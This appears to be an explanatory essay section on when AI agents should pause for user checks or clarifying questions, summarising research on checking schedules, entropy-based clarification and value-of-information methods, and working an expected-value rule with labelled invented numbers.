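An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step completes about 35% of ten-step tasks without an error (0.9¹⁰). Checking every step takes a lot of the user's time, but waiting until the end can mean redoing most of the work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the checking schedule that takes the least time in *When Should Users Check?*.

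They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents. People usually confirmed whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers built their model on this pattern. If the user last confirmed step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task is the sum of:

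- the time to confirm step j
- P(no error up to j) × the shortest expected time from j to the end
- for each step m from i + 1 to j, P(first error at m) × (time to find the error + time to correct it + time to redo steps m to j + the shortest expected time from m − 1 to the end)

An algorithm starts with the check that always follows the last step and works backwards, finding where the next check should go after each earlier step. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less at each step, but only the final check when it was right 99% of the time. If one part of a task was especially error-prone, the checks clustered there.

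Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

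The result for early errors matters most here, because an agent that has misread a request usually goes wrong from the first step. The user could avoid having to undo hundreds of moves by checking the first few files the agent sets aside.

But the model assumes that users' checks are always right. Once a user confirms a step, the model assumes that everything before it is correct and that any error comes later. A user who wrongly approves step 3 would then look for the error in the wrong place if the final result is bad. In the researchers' observations of the commercial agents, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 runs, in some cases because it was unclear what counted as an error. The larger experiment measured time and preferences, but not how often people approved a wrong step.

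The simulated agent also made an error in six of each participant's seven runs, so there was nearly always something to find. With a more reliable agent, the same checks would mostly interrupt good work. People may not be good judges of when they need a check. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered simple, such as filling a shopping cart, even though real agents often failed at them.

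### Deciding when to ask

An assistant can estimate whether a question is worth asking by simulating what the user might mean. In a method from Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, a language model writes a clarifying question, generates ten possible answers and groups those that mean the same thing. It then measures how widely the answers are spread, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

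Here p is the share of answers in each group. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. 80% of the simulated answers are about awards won and 20% are about nominations, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. In another, the user wants a translation of "There, on the trunk." The answers split 60% to 40% between part of a car and a storage chest, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the assistant could ask only one question, it would ask about the trunk.

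In four of six tests, the method was best at identifying requests that would benefit from clarification, but its advantage was small. Its scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models it used are now very old.

Entropy also ignores what is at stake. Two readings of a request may be equally likely, but if both lead to nearly the same result, there is little reason to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore estimate how much better the assistant's decision would be if it knew the answer:

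net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − value of acting now − cost of asking

The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. In a test on medical diagnosis, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much as in an animal-guessing game, this method kept asking questions after a method with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. It matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But when the penalty for each question was very high, it sometimes asked too many and scored lower than an assistant that asked none.

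An AI can also check its understanding by acting, if the user corrects a wrong result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a method called REVOIR, which simulates how users with different intents would answer a question and how they would respond to a result. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

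In another test, REVOIR answered ambiguous questions for simulated users. When they could correct its answers, it relied more on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than when its first answer was final. The other methods needed more. Giving a model more time to reason didn't produce the same judgment. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, even when its answers got worse.

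All of these users were simulated. Acting first works only if people object to wrong results, and real people often don't, as the callers to Bohus's room-booking system showed. An assistant that relies on corrections needs an estimate of how often its users will notice and report a mistake.

### A rule for choosing a check

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for choosing between acting and asking. Let p be the chance that the reading is right, G the gain from acting on a right reading, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Let t and f be the true and false acceptance rates for the check, and c the cost of asking. If a no means that the assistant doesn't act, then:

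value of acting at once = p × G − (1 − p) × L

value of asking first = p × t × G − (1 − p) × f × L − c

Doing nothing has a value of 0. The assistant should choose whichever option has the highest value.

Suppose the assistant's reading has an 80% chance of being right, and acting on it gains 10 if it is. As in the earlier invented example, users approve 95% of right readings and 60% of wrong ones when the assistant asks for a plain yes. When it asks a more discriminating question, such as whether the signed contracts should go, suppose they approve 90% of right readings and 10% of wrong ones, figures that are also invented. The table shows the expected values before subtracting anything for the trouble of asking.

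| | Wrong reading loses 50 | Wrong reading loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 7.6 |
| Ask for a plain yes | 1.6 | 7.36 |
| Ask a discriminating question | 6.2 | 7.16 |

When the loss is 50, for example, the discriminating question is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 50, or 6.2. Without a question, the assistant would do better to leave the task alone. A plain yes makes acting slightly better than leaving it alone. The discriminating question is worth 4.6 more than the plain yes, so it would be the better choice even if it took considerably more of the user's time.

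When the loss is only 2, acting at once is best even if asking carries no penalty. A question prevents some small losses, but it also leads users to reject some correct readings, and each rejection gives up a gain of 10.

Asking the discriminating question becomes better than acting at once when the loss reaches about 4.4. Asking for a plain yes is never the best option, whatever the loss, unless it is less trouble than asking the discriminating question. If the loss is 10, for instance, acting at once is worth 6, asking for a plain yes 6.4, and asking the discriminating question 7, before subtracting anything for the trouble of asking. The plain yes is then best only if less than 0.4 is subtracted for it and at least 0.6 more is subtracted for the discriminating question.

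A more accurate assistant has less reason to ask. If it read 98% of requests correctly and a mistake would lose 50, acting at once would be worth 8.8, slightly more than the 8.72 from asking the discriminating question. But if a mistake would lose 500, acting at once would be worth −0.2 and asking would be worth 7.82. Even a very reliable assistant should therefore ask first when a mistake would be disastrous.

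The rule understates the value of questions in one respect, because users who say no usually explain what they want instead of abandoning the task. But users can also correct a finished result, which makes asking first less valuable. Suppose they always noticed a misreading afterwards and the assistant could then do the task properly. The discriminating question would save only the loss from the misreadings it catches, which occur in 18% of requests (0.2 × 0.9). If each misreading caused a loss of 50, the question would save 9 per request on average, but if the loss were 2, it would save only 0.36, and even a mildly annoying question might not be worthwhile.

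### Burden, fatigue and respect for the user's answer

These calculations treat the burden of answering a question as a fixed number, as do the experiments by Dong and colleagues, who acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated. One question may take a user a few seconds to answer, but the tenth in an hour may make them give up on the assistant. Questions can also require people to reveal private information the assistant didn't need, such as medical symptoms.

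Needless questions can also cause approval fatigue, which makes the answers to important questions less reliable. Suppose trivial questions make users careless, so that they approve 30% of wrong readings in answer to the discriminating question instead of 10%. At a loss of 50, that question's value falls from 6.2 to 4.2. An assistant that judged each trivial question separately would not count this drop. This is a good reason to save questions for decisions that matter, even if each extra question seems like little trouble.

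Another objection is that a user who has already answered deserves to have that answer respected, and a follow-up question can sound as if the assistant doubts their word or competence. This is a strong objection to asking "are you sure?", which tells the assistant little anyway. It is weaker when the assistant has found something the user may not have known. If a user has said to delete every file unopened for a year, the assistant shouldn't ask them to defend the rule, but it can still mention that the rule covers nine signed contracts.

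Dong and colleagues argue that users should be able to decline questions or go ahead without clarification. Allowing this is reasonable when the user would bear the loss, as long as the assistant doesn't record a skipped question as a yes. In a shared folder, though, some of the loss would fall on colleagues who never saw the question, and one user's impatience doesn't give the assistant permission to risk their files.

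Sometimes the assistant can go ahead without asking by limiting the harm a mistake would do. If it moves the old files to a folder where the team can restore them for a month, a misreading might lose 2 instead of 50. Somebody still has to notice within that month that the contracts are missing.
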